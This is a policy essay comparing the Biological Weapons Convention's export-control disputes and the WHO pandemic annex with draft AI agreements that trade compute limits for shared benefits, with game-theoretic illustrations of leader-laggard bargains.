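The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids every member to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no privileged members like the five nuclear-weapon states, so complaints about unequal treatment are about trade. Article III forbids members to help anyone obtain biological weapons, and Article X requires them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology.

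Much of the equipment has both peaceful and weapons uses. Suppose an Iranian vaccine institute orders a large fermenter from a German company. Article X supports the sale. But the machine could also grow anthrax bacteria, and if it went to a weapons programme, Germany might have broken Article III. The convention has no institution to settle the matter, so the German government decides alone, sometimes on intelligence it will not show to Iran.

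Germany belongs to the Australia Group, an informal club of 42 countries and the European Union that coordinates such decisions. Australia proposed it in 1985, after Iraq had used imported ingredients to make chemical weapons for its war against Iran. Members agree on lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment that need an export license and tell one another when they refuse a license, but each government still makes its own decisions.

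Countries outside the group complain that it restricts their trade under rules they did not help write, although they have renounced biological weapons just as its members have. They make much the same complaint about the nuclear suppliers' club, but an honest buyer is worse off under the biological controls. A country can show nuclear suppliers a clean report from international inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so an Iranian institute has no accepted way to prove that its work is peaceful. Exporters reply that without inspectors they cannot rely on a buyer's word.

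### The draft inspection protocol of 2001

Both sides therefore stood to gain from inspections. In 1995, after revelations about secret weapons programmes in Iraq and the former Soviet Union, governments began negotiating an additional treaty, called a protocol, that would require countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits and investigations.

Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, describes the talks in *The BWC Protocol* (2004). Developing countries and China agreed to negotiate only if the talks also covered Article X. Western governments accepted this condition to get the talks started and hoped to contain it later.

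Some developing countries then went well beyond asking for technical help and sought a legal duty on rich countries to help pay for new laboratories and vaccine plants. In 1999 they proposed that whenever requests for technical assistance exceeded the planned number, these requests should take the place of inspectors' visits to randomly chosen facilities, which were meant to make cheating riskier. In a year with many requests, the inspectors would have made no random visits.

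Iran, India, Pakistan and China drafted a section on exports that would have required a country to license a sale whenever the buyer's government gave assurances of peaceful use. A panel of experts could have overruled a refusal by majority vote, and members would have had to "invalidate" existing discriminatory export-control groups, meaning the Australia Group.

An appeal panel is a sensible answer to secret refusals, but Ward's objection to it is also strong. To win an appeal, the exporting government would have to show that the buyer was running a weapons programme, which could expose its spies. If it kept its evidence secret, it would have to allow the sale. A panel hearing appeals against refused licences for AI chips would face the same problem.

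In March 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise that kept the inspections but did not abolish the Australia Group. China called the compromise's treatment of Article X one-sided and asked for the "abolishment of discriminatory export control arrangements". Iran indicated that there would be no protocol without a solution on trade.

These governments also objected to the inspections. China and Russia wanted to remove the power to investigate suspicious outbreaks, and Pakistan wanted every country to be able to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security. On 4 May, China, Pakistan, Iran and others issued a joint statement that named six unresolved issues, only one of which concerned trade. The American government suspected China, Iran and Russia of keeping biological weapons programmes. A government with such a programme would have reason to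 complain of discrimination rather than admit it feared being caught, and outsiders could not easily tell it from a government that only wanted to buy fermenters.

The United States rejected the draft before any of these governments had to decide. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave the reasons on 25 July in a statement that the State Department released as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that inspectors would visit only a random sample of an almost randomly selected list. He said the visits would probably miss a weapons programme but might expose business secrets and American research on defence against biological attack. The negotiations then broke down, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

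Mahley also attacked the demands of developing countries. He said that the convention was a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty, and that he could not see why trade and aid should be "prices" for measures that protected everyone. But the draft he rejected did not abolish the Australia Group. He also said that no changes to the draft's inspection system could make it work, so the American objection to inspections would have been just as strong without the dispute over Article X.

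Researchers still dispute whether the protocol could have succeeded. Ward argues that the talks were already deadlocked and that Washington became a convenient scapegoat. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims, British specialists on the convention, call the American decision a huge mistake based on "illogical assessments".

The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives some reason to doubt Ward. He reports that China and some developing countries also attacked the chairman's compromise near the end of those talks, and then won concessions. China, India, Iran and Pakistan had joined that treaty by the end of 1997. They accepted much stricter inspections than the biological protocol would have brought, even though the Australia Group kept its controls on chemicals and had only promised to review them for countries that obeyed the treaty. The chemical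 treaty also restricted trade with non-members, which gave them another reason to join. The biological talks might have ended the same way, though Ward thinks the objections in 2001 were broader and more intense than before.

India joined the Australia Group in 2018, although it had helped draft the demand to abolish the group. Mexico, which had joined China and India in a milder statement against the controls in 2001, became a member in 2013. Neither country had obtained the multilateral export rules it wanted. India, like China with the nuclear treaty, accepted an unequal arrangement once it could take part on the privileged side.

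### The working group of 2022

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification in 2022, when their review conference set up a working group whose seven topics included cooperation under Article X as well as compliance and verification. The benefits of cooperation were still vague. According to the working group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the conference decided "to develop with a view to establishing a mechanism" for cooperation.

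The group can adopt its report only by consensus, so a single member can block it. In December 2025 the group failed to finish its report, with about half of the text agreed (CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025)). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) puts the share at 93.5 percent by the end of August 2026, including passages accepted only informally. Delegates could still withdraw their consent to any part if the whole report failed.

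When the last five days of talks began on 7 December 2026, delegates had still not agreed on a report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded them in a video message that the convention had no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). After more than fifty years in force, it still lacked the benefits that developing countries wanted and the inspections that others wanted.

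The long-running dispute over exports accounts for part of the delay. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), published by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes controls on transfers as deeply contested. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refused licences, while exporting countries want to keep the final say. Guthrie thought this was probably the hardest remaining issue.

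But in August India, once a leading complainant in the dispute over trade restrictions, helped mediate it. India and Norway led a small group that found wording for a paragraph on the restrictions, mainly by recalling what earlier conferences had accepted. One part of the paragraph remained open.

Other delays had little to do with discrimination. Guthrie reports that Iran repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation had supported. Russia's objection to the way observers take part in the members' annual meetings has reduced those meetings to formalities since 2022. In August only the United States still opposed wording on the geographical spread of scientific experts. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) attributes the lack of progress to "just a few delegations" and says most of the others were ready to accept the overall package.

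The consensus rule gives these few governments their power. It also let the United States end the talks for everyone in 2001, although some delegations wanted to continue without US participation. If two-thirds of the members could adopt a report, as members of China's new AI organisation can, Iran would probably lose most of its power to block one over export controls. However, the main exporters might then refuse to carry out the majority's decisions, and a rule on exports would achieve little without them.

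The United States has also made the benefits harder to deliver. In August it objected to letting non-members of the convention, such as the European Union, pay into the planned cooperation fund. Every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors, and the Netherlands said it would probably not contribute if the EU could not. India pointed out that the plan had originally required contributions from all members, but these had been made voluntary to seek consensus. Guthrie noted that delegates rarely asked whether the mechanism would attract any money that donors were not already giving.

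The United States has encouraged countries to join an initiative it leads on using AI for verification, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. But its delegates in Geneva questioned whether verification measures should be legally binding.

Some delegates have begun to ask whether they should work through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Protocol bans the use of biological weapons but has no equivalent of the Convention's Article X. Guthrie heard this from individuals, not from governments. If members moved to the Protocol, countries that had held out for better benefits would lose the treaty that supports their claim.

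### Samples in return for vaccines

The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 (WHO). Members left its most disputed part, "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", to an annex. Under this system, a country that found a pathogen able to cause a pandemic would quickly share samples and its genetic sequence. Companies would use them to develop vaccines, treatments and tests, and would give the WHO part of what they made so that poorer countries did not get them last.

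In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim under Article 12 of the agreement to make 20 percent of their output available to the WHO as they produced it. They would donate at least 10 percent of their output, and the WHO could buy the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices.

Developing countries had learned to distrust looser promises. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories, because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that most Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO members adopted a framework for influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. Vaccine makers that receive samples under it sign contracts to provide benefits they choose from a list, such as donating at least 10 percent of their vaccine output in a pandemic.

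The framework did not cover coronaviruses, so companies had no obligations under it when COVID-19 arrived, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant, and other governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa.

### What is holding up the annex

Countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they have adopted the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. They first aimed to adopt the annex by May 2026. In September, most of the regional groups that spoke wanted every company that uses the pathogen-sharing system to sign a standard contract (Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Indonesia's delegate said the benefits of sharing pathogens should be "just as clear and agreed beforehand" as the terms of access.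 Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, did not want to depend on negotiations during a pandemic.

The European Union opposes such contracts, and its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised what he calls a "transactional approach". The worry about delay is reasonable. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and anyone could read the sequence without signing a contract. If every laboratory had to agree on terms first, some would start later.

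African governments propose a "federated model" in which samples and data stay under the control of countries or regional centres. A manufacturer would have to accept the centre's terms for using the data and sign a contract with the WHO on benefits before receiving any samples or data (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Algeria, which spoke for the African group in November, said that "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of countries that provide samples.

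The plan depends on countries being able to withhold something that companies need. Pakistan's delegate mentioned the objection that manufacturers can obtain the sequences anyway, and replied that finding data somewhere is different from receiving it quickly, lawfully and with a record of its origin. This is a fair point about samples, which a laboratory needs for much of its work. It is less convincing for sequences, because a scientist can post one online in seconds, much as a developer can publish a model's weights.

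Negotiators had not settled some basic questions either. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for an advocacy network that supports developing countries, reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that the September round ended without consensus on which pathogens the system covers, what laboratories and databases should do, and who should oversee it. The delegations he spoke to nevertheless thought their positions were getting closer.

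After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). Governments now aim to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, has left the WHO, so even a finished annex might not bind companies there.

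### Vague promises and fixed ones

The table compares what three agreements offer to countries that share knowledge or samples, or that give up a weapon.

| | Biological Weapons Convention, Article X | Influenza framework | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | "Fullest possible exchange" in peaceful biology | A choice from a list, such as 10 percent of vaccine output | 20 percent of vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it free |
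| Who must provide it | Member governments | Companies that sign contracts to receive samples | Companies that take part, on terms still in dispute |
| When | No date | In an influenza pandemic | In a pandemic emergency |
| Status | In force since 1975 | Adopted in 2011 | Not open for signature |

Article X specifies no amount or date, and each state decides for itself what the article requires and whether it has complied, according to *BWC Article X* (2025), a study of cooperation under the convention. An exporting country can therefore cite any training course as proof that it has kept its promise, and an importing country can cite any refused license as proof that the exporter has broken it. Because neither can be shown to be wrong, the grievance persists, and any government that wants a reason to oppose inspections can use it.

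Because the Pandemic Agreement includes a percentage, governments no longer have to argue about whether companies owe anything. They argue instead about which companies must sign and what happens before a full pandemic begins. A fixed benefit therefore needs a named provider and a legal way to make the provider deliver, as well as a number. This is difficult when governments make the promise and companies own the goods, and it would be difficult for AI too. If Washington promised Kenya access to a frontier model, Kenya would want a contract with the company that runs it.

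Fixed benefits take longer to negotiate. Governments began work on the Pandemic Agreement in early 2022 and will need more than five years to finish the annex, even if they meet the new target. AI developers release new models every few months, so negotiators might be tempted to agree on an AI limit first and promise the benefits in general terms. The Biological Weapons Convention followed roughly that order. Once its members had given up the weapons, developing countries had little to bargain with except their consent to later improvements to the treaty. Countries that felt cheated by an AI agreement could likewise withhold consent each time a compute cap had to be lowered.

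There is still little evidence that fixed benefits work better. The Pandemic Agreement has delivered nothing yet, and no influenza pandemic has tested the 2011 contracts. Better benefits would have done little to change the American view of inspections in 2001, or to satisfy a government that was hiding a weapons programme. Such benefits seem most useful with countries such as Indonesia, which had something that others needed and stated in advance what it wanted in return.

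The conflict between Articles III and X could soon directly involve AI. The chairman of the working group told delegates in August that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. A government could argue that letting anyone use a model that can do this would break the duty not to help others obtain biological weapons. A vaccine institute in Dhaka that could not use the model could answer that Article X entitles its country to use biology for peaceful purposes. By November 2026, Anthropic was giving vetted life scientists access to its strongest model, but the company sets the criteria and can change them. A treaty could fix those criteria in advance, set a deadline for answering institutes' requests and let institutes appeal. These appeals would be easier to arrange than appeals over fermenters, because an institute could prove its identity and safety standards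 without anyone revealing intelligence about its government.

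## Draft AI agreements that offer benefits for restraint

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention gave up the weapons first and have argued about the promised benefits ever since. Several researchers have drafted AI agreements that would settle limits and benefits together. No government has adopted any of these drafts, so we don't know from them who would sign. But they are specific enough that a reader can work out whom each limit would restrict and who would have grounds to call it discriminatory.

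### Four designs

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use their control of the chip supply to build an agreement that most countries could join. Members would apply common safety standards to frontier AI at home, beginning with tests for dangerous capabilities. They would share the benefits of AI, especially with members in the Global South. They would also coordinate controls on chips, cloud computing and dangerous model weights, so that countries outside the agreement could not undercut its members.

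Recipients could choose benefits such as subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help write the whole package from the start. He thinks many in the Global South understandably feel that the IAEA's aid fell short of its promises. He also thinks China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

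*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes an agency that would set safety standards and check compliance. Under a matching Secure Chips Agreement, only countries certified by the agency could import the most advanced AI chips. The agency would also promote access to AI, but the main reward is permission to buy chips at the market price. The United States and its allies were already restricting those sales. Belfield admits that critics may complain of an "unfair divide", as they did about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent the rule. He answers that export controls already affect the whole market, and that his agreement would at least give countries a way out of them.

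The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to destroy humanity if anyone builds it with today's methods, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban every training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid research that makes general AI more capable and put any group of more than 16 H100 chips under inspection. People could keep using existing models. The halt could last for decades. One sentence covers benefits, mentioning security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and the next mentions sanctions.

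In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) start from the billions of people AI may leave out. They define benefit-sharing as a fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety", so their definition includes restraint. The framework is a toolkit for governments, not a draft treaty.

| | What it forbids | What it gives | To whom | Who holds control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
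| O'Keefe | Frontier AI that fails common safety standards | Model access, computing power, training or cash | Members, mainly in the Global South | Each member at home; the chip-making allies over supply |
| Belfield | Imports of the best AI chips by countries that fail the checks | Permission to buy those chips | Any certified country | An international agency, backed by the chip-making allies |
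| Scher and colleagues | All training above 10²⁴ operations; research towards superintelligence | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Countries that join | A council led by the United States and China |
| Adan and colleagues | The spread of dangerous capabilities | A share of economic gains, technology and skills | Mainly developing countries | Governments, choosing among its mechanisms |

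None of the three draft agreements answers both the containment charge and the discrimination charge. O'Keefe offers poorer countries the most but leaves open whether a non-democracy could join. Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside his agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Scher and colleagues answer the containment charge by making China a joint manager of the whole system, but their council could add only countries with significant power or special leverage over AI. Pakistan's foreign minister opposed this kind of arrangement at the Security Council.

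### Whom a compute limit would restrict

Which countries a limit restricts depends largely on the size of the training runs it allows. An H100 running at a third of its peak speed performs about 10²² operations a year. The table assumes that speed, a 90-day run and rent of $2 an hour per chip. The purchase price is based on Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. Newer chips would make every run cheaper.

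| Size of training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Rent | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | about 39,000 | $170 million | $1.2 billion |
| 10²⁴ operations | about 390 | $1.7 million | $12 million |
| 10²² operations | about 4 | $17,000 | $125,000 |

A limit at 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Belfield expects governments to apply extra scrutiny, would restrict a few companies in the United States and China. It might also affect a government such as India's or Saudi Arabia's if it wanted to train a frontier model, but it would have no noticeable effect on Kenya or Bangladesh.

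A ban at 10²⁴ operations would restrict far more countries, because a university in Brazil or a software company in Viet Nam could afford the $1.7 million that a training run of that size costs. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that many developers use because its weights are free, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would stop anyone from training a model like it. At 10²² operations, a university department in Dhaka would need approval for a project that costs less than a car. The rule on groups of 16 chips would apply to hospitals and banks that never train a model, although they could keep using their chips in an inspected data centre.

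The ban would set the same limit for everyone, but its effects would be unequal. American companies could keep selling models they had already trained, while a Brazilian company without such a model would be barred from training one. The cut-off date in the nuclear treaty had the same effect. The ban would also restrict the United States most, since American companies plan the largest runs, and Scher and colleagues admit that the country would give up its lead.

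*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the same point with a hypothetical crisis. The United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and an American company has built a system that can do almost any remote job. China threatens war unless American development slows, and the two governments agree on checks that fall mostly on the United States. China might also receive older American models or money. A compute limit restricts whoever has the compute, so in this scenario China, which complains of containment, is the inspector.

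A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may no longer restrict even the leading companies. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in AI abilities. Belfield had assumed that abilities would keep depending on ever larger training runs, and conceded that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved enough.

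Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and governments would have to lower a compute limit just as fast to keep restricting it. A limit that at first restricted two countries would then restrict dozens, most of which had no say when the two agreed on it. If governments instead raised the limit as frontier models grew, as Belfield expects, fewer countries would object, but the limit would let more dangerous models through every year.

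Scher and colleagues want to ban research because a compute limit could hold for decades only if algorithms stopped improving. They think the ban would affect only thousands or tens of thousands of people. Some of them would be in Bangalore and São Paulo, though, and the Indian and Brazilian governments want more AI researchers.

### A model of sharing technology to stop a race

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, use game theory to ask when a leading country and a lagging one would both prefer a bargain to a race. Their paper is a preliminary draft. In each round of the game:

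1. Each country decides whether to pay for AI research.
2. A country that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both countries.
3. Any discovery may turn out to be the breakthrough that decides the contest, which they call transformative AI. Nobody knows beforehand how many discoveries it will take.
4. If neither country has reached the breakthrough, the one that is ahead decides how many of its discoveries to share.

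Ordinary discoveries yield value immediately. The two countries split that value if both have the discovery, and the leader takes all of it if only the leader has it. In every round after the breakthrough, the country that reached it first gains and the other loses.

Without an agreement, both countries do research until one wins or the laggard falls far enough behind to give up. With an agreement, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, both countries return to racing permanently.

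The leader is certain to win. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets technology without paying for research. Both countries suffer fewer accidents.

Whether the leader and the laggard would both agree depends on the gap between them. When the breakthrough matters a lot and ordinary AI is moderately valuable, the gap must be "neither too large nor too small", according to the abstract of *The IAEA Solution*. In one of the paper's calculations, a deal is possible when the gap is two discoveries. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather race because it could easily win. With a gap of three or more, the leader would rather race because it would probably win. When Stafford and Trager assume that losing does much less harm, the deal fails at every gap because the leader has too little to fear from a race. It also fails at every gap if ordinary AI is valuable enough compared with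 the risk of accidents. That could be true for real governments, since AI companies already earn a lot from ordinary AI.

The leader could also pay the laggard not to race. In some cases only payments work, but in others payments fail and sharing technology succeeds. Payments can fail because the laggard falls further behind while it takes the money, and once it can't catch up, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuses the deal at the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise.

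Stafford and Trager also find cases in which a deal survives without inspections. If the laggard might do research in secret, it may still prefer free technology to the cost and danger of cheating. If the leader might hide its discoveries, it can hand over technology on a fixed schedule. These results hold only for some payoffs, so they don't show that the United States and China could do without verification.

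The model covers two countries and fits developing countries badly, because most of them could not race and so cannot offer restraint in exchange for benefits. A leader that offers benefits only to the rivals it fears would offer them to China and perhaps India. Kenya would have to bargain with something else, such as its vote or its data-centre sites.

### What a sense of discrimination would cost

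In Stafford and Trager's model, countries care about technology, money and accidents, but not about rank. Adding a penalty for perceived discrimination can represent the pride or domestic support a government loses by accepting terms that mark it as second-class. The example below uses illustrative numbers and simplifies the model to a single round of choices.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 points, losing it is worth −40, and the laggard has a one-in-five chance of winning. Ordinary AI is worth 90 points in total, and a deal shifts some of that value to the laggard. A country that does research loses 15 points, and its research also causes accidents that reduce each country's total by 10 points.

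| | Laggard, race | Laggard, deal | Leader, race | Leader, deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning or losing | −12 | −40 | 72 | 100 |
| Ordinary AI | 25 | 40 | 65 | 50 |
| Research | −15 | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| Accidents | −20 | −10 | −20 | −10 |
| Total | −22 | −10 | 102 | 125 |

The deal is worth 12 points to the laggard and 23 to the leader. The combined gain of 35 points comes from avoiding duplicate research (15) and accidents (20). The deal's other effects only move value from one country to the other.

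Now suppose the laggard's government would also suffer 20 points of perceived discrimination. The deal would then leave it 8 points worse off than a race, so it would refuse. The leader could still win it over with a payment of more than 8 points and come out ahead. The perceived discrimination raises the payment needed for an agreement but does not prevent one. If the perceived discrimination exceeded 35 points, no payment would work, because the harm would outweigh the two countries' combined gain from the deal.

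A government that sees safety as a pretext and discounts the danger would need a still larger offer. If the laggard expects no accidents at all, the deal is worth only 2 points to it, before subtracting anything for discrimination. If discrimination takes away 20 points, the leader would have to give up more than 18 of its 23 points. Better evidence about AI's dangers could therefore help an agreement as much as a larger offer. The leader could also give up less by changing the terms so that they no longer seem to rank one country above another than by compensating the laggard for that ranking.

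A laggard close behind the leader would be much harder to satisfy. If it had an even chance of winning, with everything else the same, it would need 30 more points, even without considering discrimination. Sharing ordinary AI equally would provide only 5 of those points. The leader would have to offer a lot of money or a share in the breakthrough.

### Whether the benefits would arrive

A government that gives up something now for later benefits has to trust whoever promised them, and American chip policy has been too unsteady to earn that trust. Washington announced quotas, withdrew them, then sold China better chips for a fee. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes American technology controls as still caught between making deals with China and strict enforcement, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. If Washington promised Indonesia chips for ten years,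 Indonesia could not be sure the promise would outlast the next president.

Funding is a similar worry. O'Keefe notes that arms control bodies have often been short of money, and sees no guarantee that governments will be more generous over AI. Governments could reduce the risk by acting in steps, with each side making a small, reversible concession before a larger one. They could also copy the Montreal Protocol, which protects developing countries when promised help falls short.

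Even benefits that are delivered may leave the recipient dependent. CNAS (2025) advised Washington to support AI applications abroad partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". The reasoning is that countries with easy access to American AI will be less eager to build their own. This may be a good bargain for Kenya, which would get more from cheap, reliable services than from a data centre it could not afford to fill. But the advice also supports the Chinese warning about structural dependency, since an American institute is recommending dependence as a policy.

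O'Keefe disagrees with Stafford and Trager about whether recipients should be able to keep what they receive. O'Keefe worries that a country could leave the agreement and keep its shared chips and model weights, so he wants benefits that are "robust to their defection". Hosted models meet this condition because the owner can switch them off. In Stafford and Trager's game-theoretic model, however, the laggard can trust the leader only because the laggard keeps the technology and could return to the race. They treat hosted access as compensation similar to cash, because the user does not learn how the technology works.

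Which of them is right probably depends on the recipient. China is unlikely to stop its own research in exchange for services that Washington could cancel. Ghana has no frontier programme to restart if access were cut off, so its only protection would be a contract, a second supplier or a stock of downloaded models. A draft that offers both countries the same benefit would suit at most one of them.

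### Benefits that spread the danger

Shared technology could also help more countries build the systems that the agreement is meant to limit. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when countries use a new technology before they know how to make it safe. It finds that if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only once it has caught up with the leader. Benefits that help a weak country catch up could therefore lead it to use a dangerous technology. The bargain in *The IAEA Solution* avoids this by sharing only older discoveries and keeping the gap between leader and laggard constant.

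Computing power is harder to share safely, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a new model. A gift of 390 H100s, worth about $12 million, would be modest by the standards of development aid, but Bangladesh could use them to cross the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would therefore have to put the chips in an inspected data centre. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, donors could give a hundred times as many chips before inspection became necessary. A strict limit makes it harder to give developing countries the computing power they want most.

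O'Keefe's alternatives to chips carry less risk. Training officials to test models would help a country judge safety claims for itself and add little to its ability to build a dangerous model. Adapting a hosted model to Bengali or Swahili is nearly as safe. But neither helps a country that wants its own AI industry, and India in particular has asked for more.

### Second place and the case for pressure

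If a close rival wants more than the leader will offer, the leader might threaten it instead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to deliberately hold back China's AI development to get a deal that binds both countries. Such pressure would be useful mainly as something Washington could stop in return for China's restraint.

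Stafford and Trager's model supports Salib's premise, since in their bargain the leader is certain to win and the laggard accepts defeat. Their illustrative numbers also suggest that throttling could make China more willing to accept a deal but Washington less willing to offer one. If pressure cut China's chance of winning from one in two to one in five, a deal that had been 30 points worse for China than a race would become 12 points better. But the leader's gain from the deal would fall from 65 points to 23, and in the original model, a leader that gets far enough ahead stops offering terms altogether.

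Pressure may also fail to weaken China. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter American export controls strengthen China's AI drive by making Chinese firms more dependent on their government and so more willing to follow its priorities. O'Keefe warns that an agreement that excludes China would be much weaker if China builds its own chip industry. A threat to withhold chips loses force as Chinese chips improve, so Washington would have to use it soon.

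The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises how governing AI through computing power began as a way to control AI development in general, but gradually came to be seen by American policymakers as aimed mainly at China. A negotiator who now proposes a neutral compute limit has to overcome that history. More throttling would add to that history, and Chinese officials could cite it as further proof of containment.

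Salib could reply that nobody has yet offered China a way to end the pressure. Amodei's September plan kept the chip controls, so China's rejection of it is weak evidence of how China would respond if Washington promised to lift them once China slowed down. That promise would need support in Congress, where members have mostly wanted tighter controls.

If countries paused AI development equally, none would fall into second place, and no threats would be needed. The campaign group PauseAI, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, argues that China should want a treaty that also guarantees other nations will stop. The AI Futures Project's Plan A sets out a pause in more detail. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matched top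 human experts, and resume in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train models only in audited clusters.

Plan A's text would not require China to accept a lower rank. China would still enter the pause behind the United States if it hadn't caught up by 2035, but it would have several years to do so. That makes the plan easier for Beijing to accept than a freeze today, and harder for Washington. *Agreements Have a Clock* also argues that any such plan must leave each country time to respond if the other secretly resumes development. That time depends on how many chips each side has, so a pause that let chip stocks keep growing could become less stable every year.

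### What governments might accept

Direct evidence of what governments would accept is scarce. Official statements, such as Pakistan's on gatekeeping, give conditions but not prices.

O'Keefe's menu of benefits would suit Bangladesh and DR Congo, which have asked for practical help. He also wants to involve recipients from the start, which partly meets China's demand for equal participation and decision-making. Under both his proposal and Belfield's, however, the countries that make the chips could still cut off everyone else, so neither offers equal decision-making. Scher and colleagues offer it to China alone. India would probably accept a threshold of 10²⁶ operations more readily than one of 10²⁴, because the lower limit would stop it from training the models it has insisted on.

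The value to China of the main benefit, American chips, is disputed. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that China does not want the chips that the Trump administration offered. CNAS (2025) likewise rejects the idea that China would stay "hooked" on American technology, given its drive for self-reliance. Yet Chinese companies reportedly ordered H200s in large numbers. The companies want the chips now, but the government wants to end its dependence on them. An offer of chips might therefore secure a short agreement but would be a poor basis for a long one.

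A private remark suggests that some in Beijing distrust arms control as a model for AI agreements. Townhall's opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a meeting there at which the writer mentioned how the United States and the Soviet Union had gradually learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons. Someone replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark from an unnamed person proves nothing about policy, but the Soviet Union did sign arms agreements with a richer rival and later collapse, and a Chinese official might fear that an AI agreement would manage China's decline in the same way.

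The United States may be harder to persuade than any of the countries that complain about the AI divide. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI, and they proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, published just before Xi's visit to Washington, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would be one form of such cooperation. Neither government would have to offer the other benefits in return for agreeing, because each would be safer if the other kept the ban.
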